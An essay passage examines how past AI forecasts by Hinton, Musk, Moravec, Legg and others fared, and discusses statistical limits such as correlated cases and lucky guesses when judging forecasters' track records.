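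Optimists also got predictions wrong in these years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as misses. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would make radiologists unnecessary within about five years, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were too early about AI writing 90% of code and agents joining the workforce. The site picks the most prominent claims and gives no credit for predictions that come true late. Todd does allow for lateness, and he thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of what their well-known scenario of very fast progress had predicted, and later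 at about 75%. Hinton's error is of a different kind and resembles the one about driverless cars, because AI became good at reading scans but hospitals kept their radiologists.

### How much one history can prove

All sixteen forecasts in the first table share one history. Lanier, Silverstein, Fortner, Coulom, and Koch and Tononi missed for largely the same reason, that large neural networks worked. If those networks had stalled in 2012, several of these misses would be hits and Legg would look reckless. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a group of n related ones is worth with

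n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between them. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts about AI, but if it were 0.5, sixteen would be worth about two. So the record can show that an argument had a false premise, which takes only one good counterexample. It can't show that people who extend curves will usually beat people who don't.

The extrapolators whom people remember may also just have been lucky. Suppose 20 people each pick a year at random from the 40 between 2010 and 2049. The chance that at least one of them lands within a year of the right answer is about 79%, and afterwards that person will seem to have had a method. To avoid this problem, a commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* suggests choosing the predictions to study by a fixed rule, before looking at who was right. The post itself holds that futurists have been good at predicting what will be possible, but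 have expected it too early and have been poor at foreseeing which products would sell. This is based on its writer's impressions from tracking down many old forecasts.

Luck is a serious objection to crediting Legg's date, and would be to crediting Kurzweil's if human-level AI arrived in 2029. It is a less serious objection to Moravec's price curve, which he published in 1988 and revised in 1998, and which could be checked many times. The 2022 tournament is also some evidence against luck, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and simple extrapolation still did at least as well as the forecasters. Some extrapolators were wrong too, including Fortner, who extended a curve just as Kurzweil did, but a flat one.

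A prediction can also get the date right for a wrong reason, as Hsu's did. His score of 0.06 fairly reflects his account of chips but overstates how good his account of Go was. Readers could already find the flaw in his account of Go in 2007, because he had published each step of his reasoning and Go programmers could check it against their own programs.
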